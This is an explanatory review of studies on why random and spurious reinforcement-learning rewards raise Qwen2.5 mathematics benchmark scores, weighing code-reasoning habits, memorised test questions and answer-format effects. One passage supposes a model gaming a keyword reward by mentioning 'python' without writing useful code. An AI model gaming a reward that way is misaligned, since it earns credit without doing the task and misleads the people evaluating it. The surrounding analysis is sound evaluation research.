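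The verified run also shows why the score does not measure the effect of switching. The model initially answered 175 questions in words. Accuracy rose from 27.8 to 77.8 per cent on the 72 that it later answered with code, and from 28.2 to 88.3 per cent on the 103 that it continued to answer in words. The larger improvement came without code, so switching to code was not the only way to correct the original answers.

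In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 78.7 per cent of the gain came from questions where the model switched from words to code. In Qwen2.5-7B, an average of 93.9 per cent came from questions where it switched from code to words, counting only the rewards that changed the model's strategy. Shao and colleagues conclude that training largely steered each model towards the strategy it was already better at.

This fits rewards that carry information about the answer, since a model that is more accurate when it reasons in words will earn more reward by doing so. It fits random rewards less well. Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2 per cent of its responses, and code was associated with lower accuracy. If clipping strengthens common habits, random rewards should have made the model use code even more often. Its code use did not fall under random rewards, yet its MATH-500 score rose by at least 13 points, so something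 else about its responses must have improved.

### Whether more code is enough

A simple calculation shows how much of the random-reward gain could come from more frequent code alone. If a model uses code in a share *p* of its responses, its overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = p \cdot a_{\text{code}} + (1-p) \cdot a_{\text{words}}$$

where the two values of *a* are its accuracies with and without code. At step 150 of the random-reward run, *p* had risen from 0.65 to 0.82. If both accuracies had stayed the same, the score would have been

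$$0.82 \times 60.9 + 0.18 \times 28.0 = 55.0$$

The actual score was 65.0 per cent. By this estimate, the extra code accounts for 5.6 of the 15.6 points gained, or just over a third. Even if every response had contained code, the score would have reached only 60.9 per cent.

The contribution score for the same run was 82 per cent. It differs because it counts all 64 additional correct answers on the 142 questions that switched to code, whatever the cause. The calculation counts only the net change, which is 85 more responses with code, since 57 questions switched away from it. Multiplying 85 by 32.9 percentage points, the difference between the two original accuracies, gives 28 additional correct answers.

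Both numbers are only estimates of the effect of using code. The contribution score overstates the effect if accuracy on the questions where the model switched to code also rose for other reasons. The calculation understates it if those questions were unusually easy to solve with code, which seems possible because the model got 69.0 per cent of them right after switching, compared with an average of 60.9 per cent with code before training.

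The missing ten points come almost entirely from the responses without code. Accuracy with code rose only from 60.9 to 61.7 per cent, while accuracy without code rose from 28.0 to 80.0 per cent. This is partly a selection effect, because the 90 questions that the model answered without code at step 150 were easier than average. The base model had already got 49 of them right. After training, the model got 72 right, so it also improved on the same questions.

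The improvement may have come from the model finishing more solutions and repeating less text, and it may also have come from recall. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports that training with spurious rewards activates a circuit that Qwen2.5 uses to retrieve memorised solutions instead of reasoning. The model can give a memorised answer after a few lines of algebra as easily as after a Python program, so recall could raise accuracy in either style.

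### Forcing the model to write code

Testing whether writing code improves accuracy requires changing only how often the model writes it. Shao and colleagues first did this without training, by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Change in points | Usual prompt (%) | Forced opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
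| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 36.8 | 8.2 |

Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to open its responses with one particular sentence raised its accuracy to 64.4 per cent, almost exactly the same as after 150 steps of training with random rewards. The forced opening changes no parameters, so the base model must already have been able to solve the 75 additional problems.

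The result also suggests that the calculation above underestimated how much code helps. If the opening made no difference to the 325 questions that the model already answered with code, the model must have got 124 of the other 175 right, or 71 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in words. That is close to the 69 per cent it reached on the questions where it switched to code under random rewards. If the assumption holds, switching to code could account for most of the improvement on those questions.

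The forced opening sentence does more than make code more frequent. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2 per cent of its responses, and those responses were 39.9 per cent accurate. If the sentence had only raised the share to 100 per cent, the model's score would have fallen from 41.6 to about 40. It fell to 22.2, so the model must have solved the problems differently when it had to start with that sentence. The sentence may also change how Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves problems, but for the better. That model's score is sensitive to prompt changes unrelated to Python. In the one-problem experiments, a worked example about wind pressure raised it to 75.4 per cent.

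The Llama models' large losses are easier to interpret. When a response starts with Python code that is never run, the model must predict the program's output, and the Llama models had shown no sign of using this technique on mathematics problems.

Qwen2.5-1.5B does not fit its group. It never wrote code unprompted, yet it gained ten points when forced to. Shao and colleagues conjecture that it is better at code reasoning than the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but say they do not know why, since both models had the same pretraining data. The 1.5B model started at 3.0 per cent, so almost any change that made it produce an answer might have helped. Even so, the result shows that a model may have an ability it never uses in 500 responses.

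### Rewarding the word "python"

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues kept the usual prompt and trained the models with a reward of 1 for any response that contained "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in more than 99 per cent of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models' scores rose by at least as much as they had with the forced opening, while the other models improved little.

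This reward never looks at the answer, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it is not independent of correctness. The base model got 247 of the 500 questions right, 198 of them with code, and it used code in 127 of its 253 wrong responses. The measure J from Gupta and Joshi's survey is therefore

$$J = 1 - \frac{127}{253} - \frac{49}{247} \approx 0.30$$

By the same arithmetic, J is about −0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.02 for OLMo2-7B-SFT. Rewarding a single word weakly rewarded correctness in the model that improved, but was close to uninformative about correctness in the other two. These figures are only a rough guide to the training signal, because they compare responses to different questions, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same question. They still help explain why the same rule helped one model and not another.

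A model can also satisfy the rule by mentioning Python without writing a useful program. Qwen2.5-Math-7B evidently did not do this very often, since the scores rose.

### Forbidding code

If code reasoning drives the gains from weak rewards, those gains should disappear when code is no longer rewarded. Shao and colleagues tested this by changing three of their rewards so that a response earned a 1 only if it met the original rule and did not contain "python".

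Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when the format reward required a boxed answer and no code. This is the clearest support for the view that the format reward works by making code more frequent. It also agrees with the strategy split, in which 75 per cent of the gain from the format reward came from questions where the model switched to code.

With the wrong-label reward, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as it had when code was allowed. It also improved on AMC and AIME, but less than it had with code. The verified reward also continued to work.

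These results are hard to reconcile with code as the main source of the wrong-label gain. The base model was right only 28 per cent of the time when it didn't use code. If training had only switched its responses from code to words, without changing their quality, its score would have fallen by about 21 points. The score instead rose about as much as usual, so the model must have become much better at answering in words within some 60 steps, while training on wrong labels.

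The two rewards probably differ in effect because a response must still reach a particular answer to match a wrong label, whereas the format reward, once code is forbidden, gives good and bad boxed solutions the same advantage. Shao and colleagues suggest more generally that the wrong-label reward brings out other useful behaviours when code is unavailable, such as less repetition.

Banning code helped the models that were less accurate when they used it. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with the format and wrong-label rewards alone, but when Shao and colleagues added the ban, it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the wrong-label reward. Qwen2.5-7B also often did better with the ban. For these models, the ban may have been the useful part of the reward because it pushed them away from a poor strategy.

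The authors report this test for the format, wrong-label and verified rewards, but not for the random one. A random reward combined with a ban on code would no longer be random. It would train the model directly against code, because responses with code would never earn a reward and responses without it would earn a reward half the time. A neutral test of the clipping explanation would have to stop code from becoming more frequent without rewarding its absence, for example by training only on groups in which every rollout uses the same strategy.

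The first version of Shao and colleagues' paper calls code reasoning an illuminating case study, and their 2026 conference summary describes it as one example of a behaviour that training can amplify. They never presented it as the whole explanation. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed the dispute in October 2026, list amplified code reasoning as one of three competing explanations, alongside contamination and the strength of the model. They consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

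### Where the habit may have come from

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65 per cent of its responses before any of this training, so the habit must have come from its earlier training. The accuracy of the outputs it invents for its code also suggests this. On Interconnects, Nathan Lambert describes a comparison on one such calculation, in which OpenAI's o3, working without code, got about eight decimal places right and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model went wrong at the fourth. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has only seven billion parameters but writes 16 correct digits after a `print` statement, so it has probably seen a great many programs followed by their outputs.

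Lambert suspects that Qwen's developers used synthetic training examples written by a model with access to mathematical tools. These examples would contain code and its real output, so a model trained on them would learn to write both. He also suspects that some of the examples had the same wording as benchmark questions but different numbers.

Shao and colleagues looked for traces of such data by replacing 999 in the base-six question with 1,000, 998 or 100. The model wrote similar code each time and gave the correct answer. It had got the original question wrong, so it cannot simply have memorised that answer and adapted it, but it did reproduce the procedure and the form of the solution.

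They then kept the numbers and changed the wording. The new question described a quantity of objects and asked how to write it in a positional system that uses only the digits 0 to 5. The model recognised this as a conversion to base six, but it wrote no code for any of the three numbers they tried. It solved 999 and 998 correctly in words, including the version it had got wrong with code. For 100, it wrote that 2 × 36 + 0 × 6 + 4 equals 76 and then answered 204. The correct answer is 244.

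Shao and colleagues infer that the model uses code when a question resembles training examples that came with code solutions. If it used code 65 per cent of the time regardless of wording, three responses in a row without code would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate a pattern, and all are versions of one question. A stronger test would reword several hundred questions, sample each version many times and compare how often code appears.

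*Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained its own models on known mixtures of data, so it did not have to guess what the training data contained. It found that reinforcement learning often made the smaller models converge on the answer format of a single pretraining dataset. Qwen's training data remain unavailable, and Lambert concedes that nobody can be sure without them. If his suspicion is right, the model was trained on near copies of the test questions, though not on the exact questions.

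## Memorised test questions as an explanation of the gains

If Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from near copies of benchmark questions, it may also have learned from the questions themselves and their answers. Weak rewards could then raise its score by making it more likely to repeat memorised answers. The gains would still come from pretraining, but through memory of the test rather than a way of reasoning.

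*Reasoning or Memorization?* makes the case that memorised test questions explain the gains. It considers two reasons why spurious rewards help Qwen but not Llama. Qwen may have memorised the test, or it may be so good at mathematics that even noisy training helps. The paper argues that if the second were true, spurious rewards should also work on questions Qwen had never seen.

### Completing a question from its first words

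To look for memorised questions, the team gave each model the first 40, 60 or 80 per cent of a question and had it generate the rest, taking the most probable token at each step. They then counted how often the model reproduced the missing text exactly.

One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question, about the divisors of *n*, and answered it incorrectly.

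The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60 per cent.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

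Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 273 of the 500 MATH-500 questions. Llama's low score shows that the endings are not easy to guess. The last row uses the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, and neither Qwen model reconstructed any of its questions. When shown 80 per cent of each LiveMathBench question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama each reconstructed 5 per cent of them, so a few endings can be guessed when little of the question is missing.

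This is good evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained many MATH-500 questions. To test whether the model had also memorised the answers, the team checked how often its continuation included the correct one. Given 60 per cent of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6 per cent of MATH-500 right and Llama got 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench Qwen got only 2 per cent, but little can be concluded from that, because it solved only 7 per cent of those questions when it saw them in full.

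On the older contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems whether it was given the whole question or only the first 40 per cent. It solved 44 of the 83 AMC problems with the whole question and 36 with the first 40 per cent.

Even so, a model could recall a question and then work out the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2 per cent of the complete MATH-500 questions in the same test. If it had solved the questions it reconstructed at that rate, and no others, it would have scored about 39 per cent on the truncated versions. It actually scored 53.6 per cent. Remembered answers could explain the difference, but the reconstructed questions may also have been easier than average, or the model may have solved some questions from close but inexact reconstructions. The partial-prompt test detects contamination of the benchmark but does not show how the model reaches its answers.

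The test can also miss contamination. The base version of Qwen3-14B, a newer model, completed 43.6 per cent of MATH-500 questions exactly, while the fine-tuned version completed 7.4 per cent. Both versions share the same pretraining data, so a low completion rate in a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that the questions were absent from its pretraining data.

Contamination on this scale affects much more than the experiments with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a model, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi consider every result from Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 to be in doubt, and recommend testing on benchmarks newer than the model.

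### Spurious rewards on generated arithmetic

To test Qwen on questions it could not have memorised, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and combines them at random using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The resulting benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

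$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365$$

A model will rarely produce every decimal place of such an answer, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be earned. The team therefore gave partial credit. For a model's answer *a* and the correct answer *b*, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

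where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998. An answer of 8500 loses the whole first half of the reward because it is off by more than 1, but very little of the second half because the error is only 1 per cent, so it earns about 0.495.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, in separate runs, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping the other 300 of each length for testing. They compared an accurate reward with coin-toss, wrong-label and inverted rewards.

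With accurate rewards the model improved steadily, and its score eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With inverted rewards it collapsed quickly. Random and wrong-label rewards left it at about its original level or produced small, unstable gains. The team attributes these gains to learning the answer format, and they faded as the problems went from five steps to ten. On MATH-500, by contrast, the team had reproduced clear gains from both random and wrong-label rewards.

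The team concludes that this rules out mathematical strength as the explanation and leaves contamination. The conclusion goes too far, because RandomCalculation, besides being new, differs from MATH-500 in requiring long decimal calculations, and Qwen's accuracy on these falls as the number of steps grows. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are strong relative to their training problems, so they would also expect little gain on ten-step arithmetic. Separating the two explanations would require new problems that Qwen already solves about as well as those in MATH-500.

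The team also compared the wording of the model's responses before and after training, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. After training with random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both sets of arithmetic problems. They interpret the higher score as a sign that the model was retrieving memorised solutions. But a model with a settled way of solving familiar problems would also produce similar text each time, so the score cannot show which of the two explanations is correct.

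They use Shao and colleagues' clipping mechanism to explain how random rewards bring out the memorised answers. Clipping lets very probable tokens become more probable, and the numbers in Qwen's MATH-500 answers already had high probabilities. On ten-step arithmetic, a typical probability was about 0.5, and clipping keeps it between 0.4 and 0.6 in each round of updates. Contamination and clipping are therefore compatible explanations here, because clipping describes how training amplifies the answers memorised through contamination. Chen and colleagues found gains without clipping, which is evidence against the clipping explanation but not against contamination.

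### Looking for recall inside the model

If Qwen had already memorised the answers, something must have kept it from giving them before training. The prompt may be part of the reason, since putting the truncated MATH-500 questions in Qwen's chat format reduced correct answers from 53.6 to 20.2 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers, and looks for this switch in the model's internal computations.

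The researchers compared the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards. They called a question "leaked" if the base model got it wrong and the trained model got it right, and "stable" if both got it right. This definition partly assumes that memorisation explains the gains, because a question also counts as leaked if the trained model merely stopped repeating itself or put its answer in a box.

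The paper first measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. Over 150 steps of training on incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the full text. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. After training, Qwen also completed truncated versions of the leaked MATH-500 questions more accurately, but it showed no clear change on LiveMathBench. A new way of solving the questions would not easily explain why Qwen got better at completing their wording, so this is some of the paper's better evidence for recall.

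Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers. Each contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and is thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge. In path patching, the researchers copied activations from one part of the trained model into the same part of the base model and checked whether the base model then answered correctly. Copying from MLPs restored more accuracy than copying from attention. The effect was strong from the early layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

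The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval and that later layers adapt to the trigger. Path patching alone does not single out layers 18 to 20, because copying from earlier layers also worked. Llama showed no similar pattern, but this is weak evidence, since training had barely improved its accuracy and so left little to restore.

Two other probes point to the same region. The logit lens converts the activations at a middle layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. For one question whose answer is 4, the researchers compared a correct response with one that answered 3. In both, MLPs from about layer 23 pushed towards "4", but an earlier signal at layer 19 was weaker in the wrong response. They also trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell leaked questions from stable ones, and it worked best at layer 20. The classifier may have detected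 difficulty rather than memorisation, since the leaked questions are the ones the base model had failed.

### Resetting layers and scaling neurons

The researchers then reset the MLPs in chosen layers of the trained model to their values before training and measured accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions.

| Model | Accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 78 |
| Trained model | 98 |
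| Trained model, layers 21–22 reset | 92 |
| Trained model, layers 18–20 reset | 86 |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained, twice as much as resetting layers 21 and 22. But the first row is a problem for the whole analysis, because the base model answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly when it was supposed to have failed them all. It must therefore have already been able to answer most of the "leaked" questions on another attempt or under other test conditions.

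Resetting layers 18 to 20 had a larger effect on Minerva Math, which the study also treats as contaminated, lowering accuracy from 88 to 72 per cent. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4 per cent of Minerva questions in the partial-prompt test. If that test is a reliable measure of memorisation, these layers matter for questions the model has not memorised word for word, so they do more than retrieve test answers.

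In another intervention, the researchers selected ten neurons in a layer and made their signals stronger or weaker while the model wrote. At layer 18, strengthening them raised accuracy on the contaminated sets by 4.4 points and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. Neither change had a consistent effect on uncontaminated questions. The selection favoured neurons that promote the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them might help the model state the answer whether it had remembered or calculated it.

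A more selective version weakened neurons at layer 19 only when a classifier flagged a question as probably leaked. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, and weakening the neurons turned 19 correct answers to these questions into wrong ones. The other 60 answers stayed correct, so either those neurons were unnecessary for them or the model could retrieve the answers in another way. The classifier flagged none of the LiveMathBench questions, so the method never weakened the neurons there, and accuracy stayed at 21 per cent. This shows that the classifier was selective, but not that weakening the neurons would have been harmless on LiveMathBench.

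The researchers also applied the layer resets on LiveMathBench, where accuracy on the questions that had improved stayed at 70 per cent in every condition. This group of questions is small, because the trained model solved only about a fifth of the 100 questions. Training raised the LiveMathBench score slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers attribute these gains to better formatting and abilities the model already had, not to memorised answers. If training brings out such abilities on LiveMathBench, it probably does so on MATH-500 too, alongside any recall of memorised answers.

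### Training prompts and test questions

Two kinds of contamination are often confused in this debate. A model may already have memorised answers to its training prompts, or it may have memorised answers to the test questions, which it can repeat to raise its score. The claim that random rewards bring out recall of MATH-500 requires only that the test be contaminated.

Chen and colleagues' reply concerns the training questions. They trained on DeepScaleR, which draws on AMC, AIME and two other collections, and they point out that Qwen2.5-Math's technical report lists none of these as sources. However, the report does list NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* cites NuminaMath as the source of its own AMC and AIME questions. Some overlap is therefore likely even though the names differ. Whether Qwen knew the training answers should matter less for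 random rewards, which don't depend on the answer, than for majority voting, where knowing them would make the labels more accurate.

The RandomCalculation experiment used new problems for both training and testing, so it cannot show which change removed the gains. Shao and colleagues changed only the test, from MATH-500 to AIME 2025, and most of the benefit from spurious rewards disappeared. This suggests that the change of test removed the gains, although AIME is also much harder than MATH-500. Training on generated arithmetic with random rewards and then testing on MATH-500 would show whether changing only the training problems also removes them.

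In Chen and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B responded weakly to random rewards, which suggests that a contaminated test set is not sufficient for a large gain. The distilled Llama model's gain would show that contamination is not necessary either, but only if that model were uncontaminated. The evidence on this conflicts. Chen and colleagues describe its base model as contaminated, but Llama-3.1-8B completed very few MATH-500 questions in the partial-prompt test.

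The gains do not rise with the amount of memorisation. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2 per cent of MATH-500 questions, well under half the rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet it gained about as much in Shao and colleagues' experiments. If recall were the main cause, Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have gained more, unless something else limited its gains.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) accepts that contamination is a concern but distinguishes it from a model's ability at a task. The same partial-prompt test found no contamination in two sets of puzzles, Operation and Counterfactual, yet both models in the study had high pass@k on them. A model can therefore be strong on problems it has not memorised. Puzzles like these avoid the main weakness of the ten-step arithmetic because they are new to the model but it is able to solve them.

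### Recall and reasoning on the same question

A correct answer alone does not show whether a model remembered it or worked it out. Changing the numbers in the question helps distinguish the two, because a remembered answer becomes wrong while a procedure still works, as it did in Shao and colleagues' base-six example.

Researchers could also ask the model for the answer with no working. The model should often still give an answer it has memorised, but not one that depends on a long calculation. Or they could insert a wrong number halfway through the model's solution. If the model still reaches its original answer without correcting the number, its working probably did not produce that answer.

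Comparing questions within MATH-500 would test the memorisation explanation more directly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 273 of the questions when given the first 60 per cent of their text, and cannot complete the other 227. If random rewards work through recall, most of the 107 additional correct answers should come from the first group, after allowing for how many questions in each group the model got wrong before training. If they work by bringing out a reasoning habit, the gains should be similar in both groups for questions of equal difficulty.

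Both explanations can also apply to a single question. When Qwen answered truncated questions correctly, some of its responses contained coherent working and valid, unexecuted Python. The researchers suspect that the training data paired benchmark questions with full solutions. A model could learn the answer, the steps that lead to it and the habit of writing code from the same text. It might recall the answers to questions it has seen while also using code to work through new ones.

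To help separate recall from habit, researchers could write new versions of all 500 MATH-500 questions, with different numbers but similar difficulty. They could then test the model on both sets before and after training with random rewards. A gain only on the original questions would suggest recall, while an equal gain on both sets would suggest a habit. If the gain on the new versions were smaller but still clear, the difference between the two gains would give a rough estimate of how much recall had contributed.

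## Answer format and prompt wording as explanations of the gains

Every gain described so far is the score after training minus the score before it, so a starting score that is too low makes the gain too large. Some critics argue that researchers in the weak-reward experiments prompted and graded the base models in ways that hid what they could do, and that training then adapted the models to those prompts and grading methods. If so, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could have gained 20 points without recalling more answers or reasoning any differently.

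### How a correct solution scores zero

Many checking programs look for an answer only inside `\boxed{}`. If a response solves a geometry problem correctly but ends "so the distance is 3√13", the program gives it zero, the same as a wrong answer.

In the one-problem experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often repeated itself at the end of a response, and the tests cut off every response at 3,072 tokens. A model may therefore set up the right equation but then repeat one line until it reaches the limit, without ever giving an answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that this repetition may explain why rewarding format alone helps so much.

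The third problem is the chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates general instructions, the user's question and the model's reply. Developers teach a model this pattern during instruction tuning. A base model has not had that training, so wrapping a question in the template can make its response worse.

### Templates and irrelevant text

Liu and colleagues, who also looked for self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, found that Qwen2.5 base models do much better at mathematics without a template. *Reasoning or Memorization?* measured the effect on MATH-500 using greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token.

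| Model | With template (%) | Without template (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6 | 72.2 | +21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 67.6 | +27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 83.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.2 | 72.8 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8 | 43.6 | +4.8 |

Removing the template raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.6 points, almost exactly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. The instruction-tuned Qwen models' scores hardly changed, as expected if the base models scored poorly because the template was unfamiliar. The gap was similar when tokens were sampled randomly instead of always choosing the most probable one. Over 16 samples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.8 per cent with the template and 68.5 per cent without it.

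The researchers conclude that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning is adaptation to the template. They also take the gain as a sign of memory recall, but the template lowered scores even on questions the model had not memorised. On Minerva Math, where the model could complete almost none of the truncated questions, its accuracy fell from 14.7 per cent without the template to 9.2 per cent with it.

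A prompt can also improve scores even when its text is irrelevant to the question. In a blog post, Shao and colleagues placed each question in filler text from LaTeX's `lipsum` command, which prints meaningless Latin-like paragraphs. Without further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with this filler than with Qwen's default prompt. The filler also outperformed the other published prompts they tried.

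Random rewards added 21.4 points to the same model, 2.0 points more than the filler prompt did. That is ten questions on a 500-question test, too few to mean much. The team presented this prompt because it scored well, which somewhat exaggerates its benefit, but luck in choosing a prompt is very unlikely to explain 97 more correct answers. It is unclear why the filler helps, but the gain shows that the default prompt gives a poor estimate of what the untrained model can do.

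Shao and colleagues report that their training results hold under several prompts, which suggests that the results don't depend on one unlucky prompt. They also report that the starting score varies a good deal with the prompt. If training brings the model to a similar final score whatever the prompt, the size of the gain depends mostly on how low the starting score was.

### Format correction in one-problem training

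*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* measured how much of its gain came from answer format. Yiping Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the sail problem again, but this time they gave a reward of 1 to any response from which the checker could extract an answer, right or wrong. The last column below shows how much of the original gain this reward reproduced.

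| Benchmark | Before training (%) | Format reward (%) | Correct-answer reward (%) | Share of gain reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0 | 65.4 | 72.8 | 80% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 83% |
| AMC | 28.1 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 67% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 65% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 15.4 | 24% |
| Average of all six benchmarks | 17.6 | 29.2 | 35.0 | 67% |

The format reward reproduced most of the gain on every benchmark in the table except AIME 2024, where a model is less likely to reach the correct answer and lose the mark only for not boxing it. The AIME figure is uncertain because the whole gain there is about 21 of 240 attempts. Training with the format reward on all 1,209 problems gave 65.0 per cent on MATH-500, no better than training with it on one, which makes sense because the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

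Rewarding correct answers added a further 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on average. The models trained with the two rewards boxed their answers about equally often, so this extra gain must come from more of the boxed answers being correct. Some other training problems gave no extra gain. With two of them, the correct-answer reward raised MATH-500 accuracy only to 64.0 per cent, about the same as with the format reward.

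The untrained model left very few correct answers unboxed, although the term "format correction" suggests that it had the right answers and only failed to box them. Wang and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B, look for the correct answer anywhere in each response. It judged 35.8 per cent of the untrained model's responses correct, compared with 36.0 per cent for the rule-based checker, and the two disagreed on only 4.2 per cent of the questions. In most of the failures, the untrained model had given a wrong answer or none.

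The share of responses with a boxed answer gives a rough idea of how much the score could rise if the model finished more solutions. Before training, 59.6 per cent of responses to MATH-500 had a boxed answer, and the model scored 36 per cent. If all the correct responses were boxed, about 60 per cent of the boxed answers were right. Finishing the remaining responses with the same accuracy would raise the score to about 60 per cent. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the model is more likely to get stuck on hard questions.

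By step 60 the model boxed 97.4 per cent of its answers and scored 69.8 per cent, so finishing with a boxed answer could account for at most about 24 of the 34 points it had gained. Accuracy then rose to 74.0 per cent at step 1,860 while the share of boxed answers fell slightly, to 94.2 per cent, so boxing cannot explain the late improvement.

### Answers that move into the box

On multiple-choice tests, by contrast, a base model often states the right answer somewhere the checker doesn't search. Lyu (2026) measured this in *Same Answer, New Box*, using models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning and released. Developers often train such a model on mathematics, test it on other subjects and take any improvement as evidence that its new skills transfer.

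In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered a question about a runner's average speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version trained by reinforcement learning also chose B, but put the letter in a box. If the extractor, the part of a checking program that finds the answer, reads only boxes, it counts only the second response. With such an extractor, measured accuracy on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, was 30.6 points higher after training.

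Lyu then graded the same outputs with a second extractor. It accepted an answer in a box, after phrases such as "the answer is", after "option" or "choice", or on a line of its own. If it found none, the response counted as wrong, whichever model had written it. The gain on ARC-Challenge fell to 9.8 points. If *g*<sub>reported</sub> is the gain according to the public extractor and *g*<sub>fixed</sub> the gain according to Lyu's, the format share is

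$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{reported}} - g_{\text{fixed}}}{g_{\text{reported}}}$$

which here is 20.8/30.6, or 68 per cent.

The main result pools 46 comparisons, each between a base model and its trained version on one benchmark, using one of two prompts and one public extractor. There were four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, three based on Qwen2.5 and one on Mistral. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge and two broad tests of knowledge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Lyu included a comparison only if it showed a clear gain with the public extractor and the second extractor could read at least half of each model's responses. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the second, so answer format accounted for 82 per cent of the reported gain.

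The second extractor might have caused this result, so Lyu had language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the correct answers. Grading based on their readings gave a format share of 77 per cent. The share was 79 per cent when the prompt asked for a boxed letter and 86 per cent when it did not.

The measured gain depended heavily on the choice of public extractor. On the ARC-Challenge outputs, one that also searched the text for letters gave a gain of only 1.0 point, and one that searched for a line beginning "Answer:" gave a loss of 1.8 points. The first extractor found base-model answers that Lyu's had missed, so even the 9.8-point gain was too high for that pair.

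The 82 per cent applies to multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, graded mostly by extractors that look in the box first, so it does not measure how much of the MATH-500 gains came from format. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models boxed 96 to 97 per cent of the answers that Lyu's extractor could read, so box-only extractors reported almost the same gain as Lyu's. QwQ-32B's grading of the one-problem runs is consistent with this. The result may not hold in other set-ups. Lyu cites experiments by Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) in which most of the gain on mathematics under a strict grader came from a narrowing gap between its scores and those of a lenient grader.

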